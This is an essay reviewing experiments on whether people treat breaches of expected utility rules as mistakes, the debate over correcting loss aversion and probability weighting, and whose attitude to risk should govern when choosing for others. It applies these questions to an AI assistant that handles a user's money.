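Before showing people any gambles, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked them which rules they wanted to follow. For each rule, the 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, could either have the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect how much money they took home.

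Suppose someone prefers a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15. Under the independence rule, they should also prefer a 25% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $15, because the second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing added to both options. If they had adopted the rule, they would automatically get the 25% chance of $10. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule, to catch people who would agree to anything. The reversed independence rule would give this person the 20% chance of $15.

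Subjects adopted the six standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. They then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which tempted them to break the rules. Of those who had adopted independence, 75% broke it at least once. Finally, they saw each conflict on a screen and could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later repeated the independence part online with 500 people.

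| Rule the person had adopted | Conflicts | Kept the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules, lab | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, lab | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reverse of independence, lab | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

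The first row combines very different rules, so it supports Savage less than it seems to. Under one rule, if you pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the others is no longer available. People changed their choices to fit that rule in 78% of conflicts, compared with 34% for independence. Online, they changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its reverse, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unappealing. Some people probably just followed whatever rule was on the screen, though those who adopted the reversed rule may also have been paying less attention.

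Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the lab data one rule at a time. They found clear evidence that people favoured the standard rule over its reverse when revising their choices, but only for two of the six rules: transitivity and the rule about unavailable options. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the second result, with smaller effects. For independence, they found no evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes, which is consistent with Slovic and Tversky's results and later replications.

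Leaving a conflict alone isn't good evidence of a considered choice either. Another of the rules is to pick a gamble if its chance of winning any given amount or more is at least as high as the alternative's. More people adopted this rule than any other (90%), but 85% of them broke it, and they left 49% of these conflicts alone. It is hard to believe that so many had thought it over and wanted to keep both the rule and the choice that broke it. People were least likely to change their choices to fit three rules that all involve combining probabilities, so many may not have understood the conflict.

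Participants may also have been tired. The share of conflicts they kept rose from 31% at the first opportunity to revise to 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people adopted more rules and had more conflicts to settle, and the share rose from 33% to 65%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online group a test made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with the independence rule, people with below-average scores changed their choices more often than they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the better scorers to favour it more. But some people may have had a good reason to defer to the rule. One participant reported switching the choices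 that had been hardest to make, and it is reasonable to use a rule to settle a close decision.

The experiment can't show whether revising made people more cautious, because Nielsen and Rehbeck chose the gambles to produce as many violations as possible. Someone who took the sure $10 and then the 20% chance of $15 could make the two choices consistent by changing either one.

### Giving people a reason to break the rule

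Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design favoured the rules. They removed the reversed rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". For each rule, their 237 subjects in Bonn reviewed all their relevant choices together, including those that had followed the rule.

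The gambles also gave people a possible reason to break the rules. In one pair, the first gamble offered a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9, while the second offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. The first had better odds, but a single random draw settled both gambles, and there was a 20% chance that the first would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid regretting that outcome might deliberately pick the second.

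Only 40% of subjects adopted the rule about shared prizes, which the Allais choices break, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's lab. Herweg and colleagues tested four rules and found a violation they could clearly classify in about a quarter of cases. In 70% of these, the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it, which the researchers call intentional. In the other 30%, the person accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it.

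About half of the subjects fitted a clear category overall. Of these, 52% broke at least one rule intentionally, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 24% never broke one. These figures may overstate how many people had thought about the conflict, because someone who rejected a rule at the start and then clicked through the review without reading it would also count as breaking it intentionally. People might also have a reason to choose "wrongly" in these particular gambles, so the 70% figure may not apply to risky choices in general.

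### Revisiting choices about retirement

Without stating any rules, Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to imagine choosing investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from the age of 65. One screen described an investment as a 50% chance of $150,000 a year and a 50% chance of a coin toss between $108,000 and $52,000. Another screen described the same investment as a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Many students chose differently depending on the description.

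The students then saw their two choices together and said whether it made sense for the choices to differ. They could change either choice, both or neither. When the choices conflicted, students made them consistent 46% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues also showed them pairs that already agreed, and students changed these only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider had little effect by itself. But this check can't rule out pressure to look consistent, because students whose choices already agreed had no inconsistency to be embarrassed about.

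Of the original group, 237 students came back two to four weeks later for a second session. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. But some of the conflicts they had resolved in the first session had returned by the start of the second. Their choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time before they reconsidered and 72.2% afterwards, which suggests that their preferences were becoming only slightly more settled.

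When students resolved a conflict, they said 46% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the rules, because they think reflection helped the students understand their own preferences. But we would also expect the second answer if the questions had created a new preference. When students kept a conflict, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good.

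Reconsidering made almost no difference to one kind of conflict, in which students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had first turned down a guaranteed income. Its rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that students were using the income they had given up as a reference point. But the model they tried predicted that turning it down would make students bolder, and about as many became more cautious. These students may have cared about what they had turned down, but that model doesn't explain how it affected them.

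### Becoming consistent without becoming risk-neutral

The Cornell students chose slightly riskier investments as they revised. In the simplest choices, the share picking the riskier option rose by 0.37 percentage points at each stage. But Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model showed no systematic change in the students' underlying caution, while the estimated variance of their random errors fell by about 70%. If the model is right, most students preferred the riskier options all along and chose them more often because they made fewer errors.

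Even in that model, the students were risk-averse about money. For a student with the typical level of caution it estimates, an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 a year is worth about $159,000 for certain, roughly $7,000 less than the gamble's average. That student would consistently prefer the gamble to a sure $150,000 but turn it down for a sure $165,000.

These three experiments provide less evidence about loss aversion, because none of their gambles involved losing money. Benjamin and colleagues review two older studies that are more relevant, in which people chose between risky options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Asking people to write down their reasons before choosing eliminated the effect of the wording in one study, and reduced it in all three of the other study's experiments. So reflection can weaken the influence of a reference point. But writing down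 reasons makes people worse at some other kinds of problem, so explaining a choice doesn't necessarily make it better.

### Asking a user which choice to keep

A loss-averse user might keep a £100 gift rather than risk it on a coin toss that would either win another £150 or lose the £100. A week later, the same user might turn down a sure £100 for an even chance of £250 or nothing. When the assistant points out that both offers had the same possible results, the user might decide to take the sure £100 both times, gamble both times or keep both original choices.

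The assistant has clear permission to take the £150 toss only if the user decides to gamble in both cases. If the user decides to take the £100 both times, they have resolved the conflict by becoming more cautious. So the assistant shouldn't assume that a user who admits their choices were inconsistent has given it permission to maximise their expected money.

The way the assistant asks about an inconsistency could easily affect the person's answer. It should show the two choices side by side, without marking either as the error, and make it just as easy to keep both as to change one. Before release, its developers could have it recommend gambling to some test users and caution to others. If both groups mostly do as it suggests, their revisions reflect their trust in the assistant more than their attitude to risk.

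The assistant should also ask about only a few conflicts at a time, starting with those that involve the most money, because users may tire and leave the rest unresolved. It should ask again a few weeks later before relying on a revised answer for a large decision.

If the user keeps both choices, the assistant should ask why. They might explain that the £100 they already had was for rent, while the later offer was spare money. The assistant can then be careful with the rent and take more risk with spare money. If they say the options seem equally good, it can choose either without going against their wishes. But if they dismiss the question, the assistant has learned very little, and it shouldn't record the conflict between their choices as something they value.

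## Should an assistant remove loss aversion and probability weighting before it acts?

An assistant sometimes has to act before it can show its user two conflicting choices and ask which to keep, for example when an offer expires while the user is asleep. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed a method for such cases. They measure a person's utilities with prospect theory, because it describes how people choose, and then use those utilities to calculate expected utility, because they think that is how people ought to choose. This is the prospect-theory correction, which Thoma calls "CPT debiasing". If the user values every pound equally and refuses the £150 coin toss because losses count double (λ = 2), an assistant using the correction drops the extra weight on the loss, values the toss at +£25 and accepts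 it.

### Two questions that should give the same answer

The proposal began as a solution to a measurement problem. Suppose an assistant needs to measure how good £421 is for its user, on a scale where £0 has a utility of 0 and £1,000 has a utility of 1. It can ask the user in two ways.

In the certainty-equivalence method, the assistant presents a fixed gamble and asks what sure amount the user would find equally good. For example, the user might say that £421 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of £1,000 or nothing. If £0 has a utility of 0 and £1,000 has a utility of 1, then £421 has a utility of 0.5 according to expected utility theory.

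In the probability-equivalence method, the assistant holds the £421 fixed and asks what chance of £1,000 would be just as good. The user should say 50%, but says 70%, which gives the £421 a utility of 0.7. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) found that this method produces systematically higher utilities than the certainty-equivalence method. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) mentions a study in which the utility of a single state of health ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure.

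The assistant can't ignore the gap between the two answers, because it can change which option the assistant should choose. If someone offers the user either £421 for certain or a 60% chance of £1,000, the assistant should take the gamble if it relies on the first answer (0.6 against 0.5) and the sure money if it relies on the second (0.6 against 0.7).

Prospect theory attributes the gap to a change of reference point. When the £421 stays fixed, the user treats it as already theirs, so the gamble could win them another £579 or lose them £421. Because they are loss-averse, they demand a high chance of winning. When the gamble stays fixed, they seem to compare everything with getting nothing, so they see only gains and loss aversion has no effect. They still give the even chance a weight of less than one half.

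The correction reverses both effects. Let u be the utility of the £421. In the second method, the user is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

and therefore

u = w⁺(p) ÷ [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

In the first method, u is w⁺(p). With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the first answer of 50% gives u = w⁺(0.5) = 0.42. Under the same estimates, λ is 2.25, a 70% chance of winning has a weight of 0.534, and a 30% chance of losing has a weight of 0.328. The answer of 70% therefore also gives u = 0.534 ÷ (0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328) = 0.42.

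The two answers now agree, and they suggest that the user values each pound about equally, since £421 is 42% of £1,000. The assistant compares 0.42 with the gamble's ordinary expected utility of 0.6 and takes the gamble.

### How well the correction works

This user's answers agree perfectly because we made them up to fit the median estimates. Bleichrodt and colleagues tried the correction on real answers from 48 participants. The two methods gave systematically different utilities before the correction, but not after it. This result is encouraging because the researchers took λ and the probability weights from Tversky and Kahneman's study, rather than choosing them to make their own data agree.

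The correction did less well in a harder test. In a draft of the later paper, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) report asking 65 economics students in Murcia to value two states of poor health by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Under expected utility, with each year of life counting equally, 44 of the 60 comparisons between methods showed a significant difference. Correcting the answers with Tversky and Kahneman's values reduced this to 33. The number fell to 15 with values the researchers chose to make these students' answers agree as closely as possible, so that result overstates how well the correction works.

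So an assistant probably can't rely on standard values for λ and the weights, and using the wrong ones can do harm. Suppose another user gives the same answer of 70% but isn't loss-averse and weights probabilities correctly. They say 70% because the first £421 would pay off a debt and the rest would do them much less good. Their utility for £421 is 0.7, but the standard correction lowers it to 0.42. The assistant would then give up a sure £421 for an even chance of £1,000, which is a bad bet for this user.

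Users without loss aversion may be common. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave undergraduates and MBA students choices with real money and real losses. Most of them chose as if they were looking at the net payment, even when part of it was framed as a loss. If an assistant assumes a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 for such people, it will correct a distortion they don't have.

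An assistant may be able to avoid some of the problem by asking people to compare two gambles, rather than a gamble and a sure amount. Expected utility theory fails mostly when one of the options is certain. In the Murcia study, two methods that compared one gamble with another gave utilities that didn't differ significantly, again assuming that each year counted equally, and prospect theory didn't improve on that agreement. Instead of asking about a sure £421, the assistant could ask what chance of £1,000 is as good as a 35% chance of £421.

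### The case for correcting

Thoma rejects the correction, but she first sets out the best case for it as a form of means paternalism. Economists commonly give four reasons for leaving people's choices alone: wellbeing may just consist in getting what one prefers; people usually know best what is good for them; the state should stay neutral between ideas of a good life; and overriding someone's judgement can insult them or intrude on a decision that is theirs to make.

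These reasons are weaker when only the means to a person's goal are in question. If someone gets on the wrong bus because they misread the timetable, we don't make them better off by respecting their preference for that bus. An adviser who knows the timetable can help them without an opinion on where they should go.

An adviser can help in this way only if it knows the person's ends and has good reason to think it can choose better means. Inconsistent choices alone don't provide either. A user who wants a £200 prize under one wording and £130 under another has to change something, but the assistant can't tell what from the two answers alone. The correction seems to solve this problem by treating the measured utilities as the user's ends, so that the ends come from the user rather than the assistant, and using expected utility theory to choose the means.

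Using the uncorrected answers isn't neutral either, because in the example above the assistant's choice of question would have decided whether the user got £421 or a gamble. Li, Li and Wakker (2014) argue more generally in *If nudge cannot be applied* that an adviser can't always avoid paternalism or respect what consumers choose, though they expect readers to keep disagreeing about this.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend corrected utilities only when an analyst can't resolve the biases in a session with the client. In a passage that Thoma quotes, they also say they want to correct only the loss aversion that depends on irrelevant changes of wording. They count a client's real reasons for minding losses more than gains as part of the client's utility.

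### The same choices from different ends

Thoma's first objection is that an assistant can't tell from choices whether the measured utilities include everything the person cares about. Two users could make exactly the same choices, all fitting λ = 2 and a straight utility line, even though one cares only about how much money they end up with and the other also cares, for its own sake, about the probability of not making any loss. Both refuse the £150 toss, but an assistant that removes loss aversion accepts it for both. It then ignores one of the second user's ends, so it is no longer correcting only their means.

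More data about their choices wouldn't help, because these users always make the same choices. The assistant could add "and without risking a loss" to its description of the second user's outcomes, but it would first have to know that this user cares about risking a loss.

This problem is worse because Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker designed the correction for cases where nobody can talk to the client. In those cases, an adviser is least likely to know what purpose the client's caution serves. If the adviser can ask, the client can often settle the matter, and there may be nothing left to correct.

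This is a serious problem for a government that wants to help a million strangers, but less so for an assistant, which can ask its user about losses at a calm moment and act on the answer months later, when the user is unavailable. *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (Harrison and Ross, 2018) discusses a related idea called boosting, which tries to improve people's general thinking skills and give them more ways to picture a problem. An assistant could teach its user to look at an offer both as a gain or loss and as two possible bank balances before asking for standing instructions.

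The assistant may have no chance to ask the user. Thoma thinks that doubt about the user's ends should stop the assistant from overriding them, but this doesn't follow from the doubt alone. For a user with λ = 2, taking the toss is worth +£25 if the extra weight on losses is a mistake and −£25 if it is something the user values. An assistant that averaged the two, weighted by their probabilities, would take the toss whenever it thought a mistake more likely than not. To conclude that it should hold back even then, we have to assume that wrongly overriding someone is worse than wrongly leaving them alone. Some of the reasons against paternalism support this assumption, especially the idea that the decision belongs to the user, but a designer who cares only about the user's welfare may not accept it.

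Thoma also worries that, even if the user cares only about money, the shape of the measured utility curve may partly reflect caution. The assistant would then mistake an unwillingness to take chances for a lack of interest in extra pounds. Here the evidence gives the correction some support. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2006) measured people's utility for money from their risky choices and also asked them directly how strongly they preferred some amounts to others. Once the researchers analysed the risky choices with prospect theory, the two measures agreed well. But, as Thoma points out, their gambles had only two possible results, both of them gains. The agreement is therefore evidence that the correction handles probability weighting properly, but not that it does the same for loss aversion, which matters most for the £150 toss.

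### Caution that expected utility allows

Thoma's second objection is that the correction imposes an attitude to risk that rationality doesn't require, even if it measures the user's ends perfectly.

Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, but he prefers 47 cookies for certain to a coin toss that gives him either 100 or none. If 100 cookies are worth 1 to him, 47 are worth 0.47, and the toss is worth 0.50 on average. An assistant that measured these values accurately and maximised their average would choose the toss, which leaves him with nothing half the time.

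However, expected utility theory doesn't tell him to take the toss. His certainty equivalent for it is 45 cookies, so we can give both the toss and 45 cookies a utility of 0.5, and 47 cookies slightly more. He then maximises expected utility by choosing the 47. The theory requires only that some utility function fits his choices, not that the function measures how much he values cookies. The correction would make him choose like his bolder cousin, Cookie Aficionado, although he had made no mistake.

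Breaking a rule of expected utility theory doesn't make all of a person's caution a mistake. The method can therefore correct too much even if, as a defender could reply, it is meant for people who break the rules and not for the Monster as described. Suppose the Monster also made the Allais choices, which no utility function fits. He would have to change at least one of them to satisfy the theory, but he could do that and still want his 47 cookies. The correction removes the whole effect of loss aversion and probability weighting, as if everyone had been trying to maximise average value and had failed. Thoma thinks it very unlikely that everyone had this aim, because people's attitudes to risk differ so much. The Cornell students who revised their retirement choices support Thoma, since they seem to have become more consistent without becoming less cautious.

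The objection depends on how we understand utility. If utility measures how much a person values an outcome, an expected-utility maximiser must be neutral towards risks to value, and the Monster is irrational after all. But that reading of utility needs an extra assumption that isn't among von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The philosopher Matthew Adler calls it "Bernoulli" in his work on measuring wellbeing. A designer who wants to use the correction therefore has to defend neutrality about value against people like Buchak and Thoma, and can't just point out that the user was inconsistent.

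### Staying close to the user's choices

Thoma prefers a smaller correction. If we accept that people should maximise expected utility, the assistant should act on the expected utility model that comes closest to the user's actual choices. This makes the user's choices consistent while changing as few of them as possible. Thoma credits Harrison and Ng with an earlier version of this procedure, and notes that Harrison and Ross had seen how far its results can differ from those of the prospect-theory correction.

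The £150 toss shows the difference. Suppose the assistant fits an exponential utility curve, a common choice:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

Here x is the change in the user's money, and R is the user's risk tolerance, with a smaller R meaning more caution. With R = £200, the toss is as bad as losing £11.76 for certain, so the assistant refuses it. The user, with λ = 2, would pay up to £12.50 to avoid it, so the curve nearly matches the user's own attitude to this bet.

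Insurance gives a similar contrast. In *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, Harrison and Ng (2016) judge a policy by comparing its premium with a certainty equivalent based on the person's own attitude to risk. If a £6 policy covers a 5% chance of a £100 repair bill, an assistant using the corrected model would decline it, because the average loss is only £5. An assistant using the exponential curve would buy it, because the cover is worth £6.38 on that curve.

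But the same curve also leads to strange refusals. An assistant that followed it would turn down an even chance of losing £139 or winning any sum, however large. No prize can have a utility above 1, so an even chance of winning adds at most 0.5 to the score. A £139 loss has a utility of about −1.004, so an even chance of losing subtracts about 0.502. The user, by contrast, would take the gamble for any prize above £278.

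In the table, each amount in brackets is the certain gain or loss that is exactly as good as the bet, according to the user or the model.

| Even-odds bet | The user (λ = 2) | Corrected model | Exponential curve, R = £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win £15 or lose £10 | Refuses (−£1.25) | Takes (+£2.50) | Takes (+£2.11) |
| Win £150 or lose £100 | Refuses (−£12.50) | Takes (+£25.00) | Refuses (−£11.76) |
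| Win £1,000 or lose £139 | Takes (+£361.00) | Takes (+£430.50) | Refuses (−£1.04) |

Each model matches the user's choice on only one bet out of three. The curve's departure from the user's wishes is by far the most expensive, because it implies rejecting a bet that the user considers as good as a gift of £361.

Changing the risk tolerance to R = £250 helps a little, because the curve then matches the user's choices on the second and third bets. But the problem that Rabin identified remains. Any exponential curve that implies refusing the £150 toss also implies refusing to risk £211 at even odds, whatever the prize. Which curve is closest therefore depends heavily on which choices the assistant has seen. If it has seen only refusals of small bets, it may learn a curve that implies absurd caution about larger ones.

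The assistant could also use a utility curve with a kink at the user's current wealth. If the user has £20,000, each pound below that level would have twice the utility of each pound above it. This is a valid utility function for total wealth and matches the user's choices on all three bets, but it stops matching them when the user's wealth changes. If the user receives £500, both outcomes of the £150 toss lie above the kink, so an assistant using this curve would accept the toss. The user has probably moved their reference point to £20,500 and still wants to refuse. The assistant could move the kink too, but then it would be following the user's loss aversion instead of correcting it.

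The smallest correction also depends on which theory of rationality we accept. Thoma assumes expected utility theory for the sake of argument. If Buchak's theory is right, the assistant can instead use a risk function with r(0.5) = 1/3. Applied to each bet separately, this model matches the user on all three bets without absurd refusals or kinks.

It would still sometimes overrule the user, taking more risk in some cases and less in others. For example, given a choice between a sure £100 and an even chance of £250 or nothing, the loss-averse user gambles but this model takes the £100.

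## When one acts for another person, whose attitude to risk should govern?

Even if an assistant could correct every mistake in a user's choices, the user would probably still be somewhat cautious, and the assistant would have to decide whether to choose with the same caution. In Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a patient must either lose 2 years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. Suppose the patient is unconscious and a doctor has to choose. A doctor who was risk-neutral about life-years would pick the risky treatment, because it loses only 1.8 years on average. But a patient with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² would consider it as bad as a certain loss of 18 × (1 − 0.9²) = 3.42 years, and would rather lose the 2. The doctor and the patient agree about the odds and about what a year is worth, so neither has a factual error to correct.

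Thoma separates three views of what the doctor should do. On the permissive view, the doctor may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own, so either treatment is acceptable. On the required view, one attitude, perhaps neutrality or great caution, is right for anyone choosing on another's behalf, whatever the patient's own attitude. On the deferential view, the doctor must use the patient's attitude or, if reasonable efforts don't reveal it, a best guess at it.

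Deferring to the affected person's attitude to risk seems more compelling when the decision would normally be theirs. A doctor treating an unconscious patient makes a choice the patient would otherwise have made, which isn't true of a health ministry deciding which hospitals to fund. An assistant with authority over a user's savings is more like the doctor.

### Is the attitude the decision-maker's to choose?

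The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. The doctor will feel responsible if the patient loses 18 years, and may be unwilling to let that happen.

Thoma points out that if the doctor's distress is what matters, the doctor is no longer choosing purely for the patient. If Bovens instead means that the doctor may choose the attitude to risk, it is unclear why the doctor may only be more cautious than the patient. Another doctor could say they can't bear to deny a patient the chance of losing no years. Bovens's argument is even weaker for an AI assistant, because its developers are the ones who would feel responsible, and they may never learn how a particular user's bet turned out.

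### When nobody knows the person's attitude

Buchak's Risk Principle, which Mogensen quotes, is to use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude within reason. She suggests that it is reasonable to care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but that this is close to the limit. In her theory, that means r(0.5) = 1/6.

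This default is very cautious. If every pound counts equally, the coin toss that wins £150 or loses £100 scores −100 + 250/6 = −£58. An assistant that knew nothing about its user's attitude would refuse to risk £100 at even odds for any prize below £500, so it would turn down some bets with an expected gain of almost £200. The £500 threshold is about two and a half times what the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study wanted.

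Buchak defends the default with an example about a carpool. A driver who discovers that the back seatbelts don't work needs everyone's permission to drive them anyway. The driver doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without. The example is persuasive, but a delay is minor compared with a serious injury, so the example is less useful for judging a choice between a possible £100 loss and a possible £400 gain.

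Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a client whose adviser is too cautious also has grounds for complaint, because the adviser has deprived them of a chance at something they value. They compare the problem to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. One misses 10% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, while the other misses 1% and wrongly flags 10%. Which test is better depends on which error does more harm. The assumption that exposing someone to a loss is always worse than denying them a gain is already strongly cautious, so it can't be an independent reason for caution.

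In work from 2021 that Thoma discusses, Buchak also offers a deeper justification, which treats a risky choice for one person as a problem of fairness among that person's possible future selves. Concern for the worst-off self, who loses 18 years, then favours the certain loss of 2. Thoma replies that this reasoning should apply just as much when we know that the patient is bold, yet in that case Buchak tells us to defer. Possible selves also differ from separate people. When we impose a burden on one person in ten, the other nine benefit because that person is harmed, whereas a patient who loses 18 years is the same person who had a 90% chance of losing none.

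In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) again argued for a close connection between taking risks for others and distributing benefits and burdens among people. She proposed a single schema for known and unknown attitudes to risk, with several ways of filling it in. To answer Thoma, she needs a unified account like this that explains why a person's known wishes override concern for their worst-off self.

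Sometimes the default seems wrong because every safe option is bad. Suppose a decent life starts at 10 on a scale of wellbeing, and we can give someone either 4 for certain or a 30% chance of 12 and otherwise 0. The gamble averages only 3.6, but it is the person's only chance of a decent life. Hecht argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take such a gamble for someone else, and that this is easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. The justification must be one the person could accept even if the gamble failed.

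Another philosopher, Julian Jonker, argues the opposite, that vulnerability gives us especially strong reasons for caution when we don't know people's attitudes to risk, for example in development policy. How cautious to be may depend largely on how much the person already has. A loss could be disastrous for someone just above the minimum for a decent life, while someone far below it may have little to lose. An assistant could therefore have good reason to be careful with the last money a user has for rent, and still help a user who already can't pay the rent to take a long shot.

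### How people choose for others

People don't seem to follow any of these rules consistently. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed the research and found that people's choices for others were only weakly related to their predictions of what those others would choose. Some studies found that people were more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and some found that they were less cautious. The average difference was very small, at a tenth of a standard deviation.

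Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies of 7,576 people and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, but the results varied with the kind of decision. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions and less cautious in social ones. With money, they took more risk for others when the options were gains and less when the options were losses, and both shifts brought their choices closer to risk neutrality. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports a similar shift when people chose for a stranger. Cautious people took more risk than they did for themselves, and risk-seekers took less, but neither group changed when choosing for a friend.

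Professionals may be more consistent between choosing for themselves and choosing for others, but the wording of the options may still sway them. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gave hypothetical choices to 1,337 people in Norway, including 271 financial advisers. Some chose for themselves and others chose for a client or colleague, and the two groups did not differ consistently. But in all four experiments, people took more risk when the options were worded as losses. Each experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least a quarter of a standard deviation, so the professionals may still have treated clients slightly differently from themselves.

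In most of this research, people choose for someone else at no cost to themselves. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had 267 people weigh money for themselves against sure sums and lotteries for someone else. About a fifth cared only about their own payments. Among the rest, 39–45% were more cautious for the other person than for themselves, 31–33% were equally cautious and 24–28% were less cautious. When the same participants chose for others at no cost to themselves, most appeared less cautious for the other person.

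The costly choices predicted participants' other decisions better, so Agranov and colleagues give them more weight. But they also mention a 2016 experiment in which Christine Exley found that people use risk as an excuse not to give to charity. Some of the extra caution in their own study may likewise have come from participants' reluctance to pay for a gift that might come to nothing, rather than from care on the recipient's behalf.

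Fear of blame could also make people cautious when they choose for others. An earlier meta-analysis, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves when a loss was possible (by a third of a standard deviation), but not when only gains were possible. It attributes this to a wish to avoid blame for losses. Such caution protects the chooser and may leave the other person worse off.

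Thoma notes that only the permissive view avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their duties to others. This supports the view only weakly, since people may be bad at choosing for others. It gives developers a better reason not to train an assistant to copy how people make these choices, because the assistant would probably learn to take different risks depending on how someone worded the options.

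### Does a lucky gamble deprive anyone of anything?

Thoma thinks the case for deferring to someone's attitude to risk depends on what kind of attitude it is. Suppose the doctor gives the cautious patient the risky treatment, and they lose no years of life from it. They will live 2 years longer than they would have with the treatment they wanted. Has the doctor deprived them of anything?

If the patient values chances in themselves, as people do on Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, then the patient's attitude to risk should govern. Whether we respect people's values for the sake of their good or their autonomy, we have no reason to treat a wish about chances differently from a wish about years of life.

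If caution is only a means of pursuing what the patient values, as Buchak holds, then the answer is no. The patient wanted years of life and got more of them. Even if the gamble had failed, the doctor would have been pursuing the patient's end reasonably. In a 2021 paper, Jacob Nebel and Buchak also argue that when reasonable attitudes to risk rank two gambles differently, there is no fact about which is better for the person, whatever that person's own attitude. So an appeal to the patient's good can't show that the doctor had to choose the certain loss.

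The doctor may still have wronged the patient by ignoring what they wanted. Thoma doubts that this argument works for every habit of choice. Someone who always picks the left one of two identical lettuces has no complaint if a friend picks the one on the right for them. If caution is an arbitrary habit like this, others have little reason to follow it.

But I think the comparison understates what is at stake. Either lettuce makes the same salad, whereas the two treatments could leave the patient with very different lives, and the patient has to live with the result. Mogensen adds that people who override someone's choice usually think they know better. A doctor who accepts that the patient's caution is reasonable, but substitutes their own attitude anyway, can't claim to know better. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a thesis by Zhou (2026) on the regulation of therapeutic AI, goes further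 and defends deference as the only appropriate response when patients' attitudes are known.

Thoma points out that people may not want others to copy their caution, which is a harder problem for deference. A nervous investor might hire an adviser because the adviser is bolder, and an assistant that copied this investor's caution would disregard their wishes. So if deference rests on autonomy, the assistant should adopt the attitude to risk that its user wants it to use. It can ask whether they want it to be as careful with their money as they are. If they would refuse the £150 toss themselves but tell the assistant to accept such offers up to a limit of £500 a month, it should accept.

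This argument applies even if the user's caution doesn't come from a sound theory of choice. Buchak's theory doesn't defend loss aversion, but a user who understands the offer and tells the assistant not to risk £100 has still given it an instruction about their own money.

### Respecting more than one person

Mogensen shows that deference can't be justified only as a way to produce good outcomes. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally rich, benefit equally from each dollar and have the usual preferences in Allais's choices. One ticket drawn from 100 decides what both receive.

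| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Plan 2 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Whichever ticket comes up, both plans pay out the same two prizes, though not always to the same people. Someone who cares only about how good the results are has no reason to prefer either plan. Yet Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer Plan 2, which gives Afryea a certain $1 million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. Anyone who thinks we ought to choose Plan 2 must believe that people's wishes about risk matter apart from the results.

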